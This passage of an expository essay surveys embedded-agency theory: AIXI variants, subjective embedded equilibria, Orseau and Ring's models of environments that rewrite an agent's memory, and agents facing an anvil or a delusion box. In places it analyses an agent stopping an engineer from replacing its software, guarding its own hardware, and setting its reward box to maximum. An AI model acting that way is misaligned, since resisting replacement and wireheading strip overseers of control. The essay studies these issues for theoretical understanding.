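Two identical AIXItl machines exploit each other in the game where mutual cooperation gives each a reward of 2, mutual exploitation gives each 1, and a lone exploiter gets 3 while the other gets 0. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other machine's choice. If it gives probability $p$ to the other machine making the same choice, cooperating is worth $2p$ and exploiting is worth $p+3(1-p)=3-2p$, so it cooperates when $p$ is above 3/4.

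Meulemans and colleagues proved that such agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs. These beliefs only have to be accurate about what actually happens. An agent could keep cooperating because it believes that if it exploited the other agent, the other would be exploiting it at the same time, and never test that belief.

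The framework drops the actions-only assumption, and versions that use self-prediction instead of full planning also drop the fixed-policy assumption. The universe still cannot affect the agent's memory or computation, and the ideal agent is uncomputable. Meulemans and colleagues point out that foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind current AI agents, also predict actions and percepts jointly. They hope the theory will help explain how such systems behave in groups.

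### Moving memory and computation into the world

All of these agents treat their memory as accurate. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) drops the assumption that the environment can affect an agent only through its percepts, and lets the environment rewrite the agent's memory.

An agent with unlimited computing power can expose some forgeries by checking whether it would have taken the recorded actions, much as the recomputing version of AIXI does, but other forgeries pass this check. For example, an environment could let the agent act for ten steps, erase the last five, change the latest remaining observation and repeat. After 1,000 steps, the environment has altered the record 100 times and left 500 entries, yet the agent would have taken every action in it. Orseau and Ring argue that even a reliable clock wouldn't protect a reward learner, because the learner's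 behaviour can become predictable enough to forge. A knowledge seeker's behaviour is harder to predict, so an environment could fool it only a finite number of times.

They also proved that an agent may need to act at random. In their example, the agent earns a point when its action differs from the one it took in the second step, and until then the environment keeps resetting its memory to the same state. A deterministic agent always repeats its action and earns nothing, however intelligent it is. With two possible actions, an agent that chooses by tossing a coin earns half a point per step on average.

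*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), by the same two researchers, goes further in two stages. The first adds the agent's memory to their earlier model, in which the environment stores the code and an outside device runs it. The second removes the device, and the environment runs the code itself. If $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, the best agent is

$$\pi^*:=\arg\max_{\pi_1:\,\ell(\pi_1)\le l} V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t}):=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

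Here $\rho$ is a model of the universe, $u$ is a utility function and $\gamma_t$ is the importance of step $t$. The formula contains no separate actions or percepts, and no maximum over later choices. The designers choose only the initial program $\pi_1$, of at most $l$ bits. The universe's rules determine everything afterwards, including how much computing the agent can do.

Orseau and Ring's formula corrects some of AIXItl's mistakes. AIXItl prefers Careless, which takes an immediate point, to Careful, which first stops an engineer from replacing the software. If ρ describes the engineer correctly, the formula ranks Careful higher, because it gives Careless no credit for cycles in which the engineer's software will be running. In the HeatingUp game, it also ranks a one-line program that always cooperates above one that searches.

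The formula drops four of the assumptions and makes it optional for the agent to receive reward as input. Orseau and Ring imagine an agent in Conway's Game of Life whose utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern of cells, its "heart", survives. The best initial program is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, which may require dodging moving patterns that would destroy it. The utility could also depend on cells far from the agent.

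Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this model is useful as a theory of intelligence because it "makes so few assumptions". Their doubt is justified if the aim is to design an agent, since the formula ranks initial programs without showing how a good one would learn or plan. The top-ranked program would be finite and the world could run it, but if ρ is a universal mixture, no general procedure could calculate the ranking exactly. Orseau and Ring themselves admit that people know too little about ρ. The formula is more useful as a standard for comparing machines. It can give different scores to a hot machine and a cool one that make the same moves, which the Legg–Hutter measure can't do.

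An agent that reasons about its future self as an ordinary part of the world can also face new problems. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) describes a formal-logic model by Fallenstein and Soares in which such an agent may put off an important task forever, because each day it can prove that its successor will do it.

### Which agents would leave the anvil alone?

Nobody has tested these agents beside an anvil, so any conclusion about their behaviour has to come from their definitions.

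Joint AIXI can learn that its actions come from a particular processor, but its planner discards much of what it has learned. To evaluate a future after the anvil has fallen, the planner conditions on the actions it would take next. This removes from the sum any program predicting that a crushed processor takes no actions. If a program instead predicts random choices among four actions, each further planned action cuts its weight by a factor of four relative to a program that predicted that action. The planner therefore relies on the programs in which the processor survived. A prediction of harm keeps its full effect only if the harm appears in the next percept, or if no percept comes at all.

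Self-reflective AIXI avoids this fault because it predicts its later actions instead of choosing them in advance. After some harmless tampering with its processor, it could learn to expect that a crushed processor would produce useless actions and earn little reward. If it gave that prediction enough weight, it would leave the anvil alone. Meulemans and colleagues' agent might need even less tampering. It expects similar agents to behave similarly, so it would treat a film of a crushed robot of its own design as evidence about its own future. The isolated robot would ignore the film. Self-AIXI could also learn that its actions become erratic after damage, but it would have to learn this separately from the physics of anvils because it initially treats its policy and its environment as independent.

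Reflective AIXI on its own would change little, since it takes its future actions as given. Oracles also affect how an agent can represent death, because they reassign the probability of programs that never produce another percept, so no probability is missing. This stops death from becoming attractive when all rewards are negative. But the oracle may reassign that probability to any percepts, including ones with high rewards, so the agent needs other programs that explicitly predict zero reward after the anvil falls.

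Orseau and Ring's formula would favour a program that avoids the anvil if ρ describes what anvils do to processors and the utility depends on the processor's work. The program might not need to learn about the danger, because the designers would already have accounted for it when they chose the program.

Modelling its own actions gives an agent no reason to avoid the delusion box. Joint AIXI, Self-AIXI, the two reflective agents and Meulemans and colleagues' agent all maximise the reward they receive, so a parcel robot built on any of them would still have a reason to set the box to 1. Orseau and Ring's formula can remove that reason if $u$ counts parcels in the right bins. The designers would then have to define a parcel in terms of ρ, a difficulty shared by other remedies for wireheading. If $u$ instead reads a number in the agent's memory, the formula favours programs that get a high number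 written there.

A robot could therefore learn to avoid the anvil and still use the box. Like Ring and Orseau's mortal reward learner, it would then have a reason to guard its own hardware.
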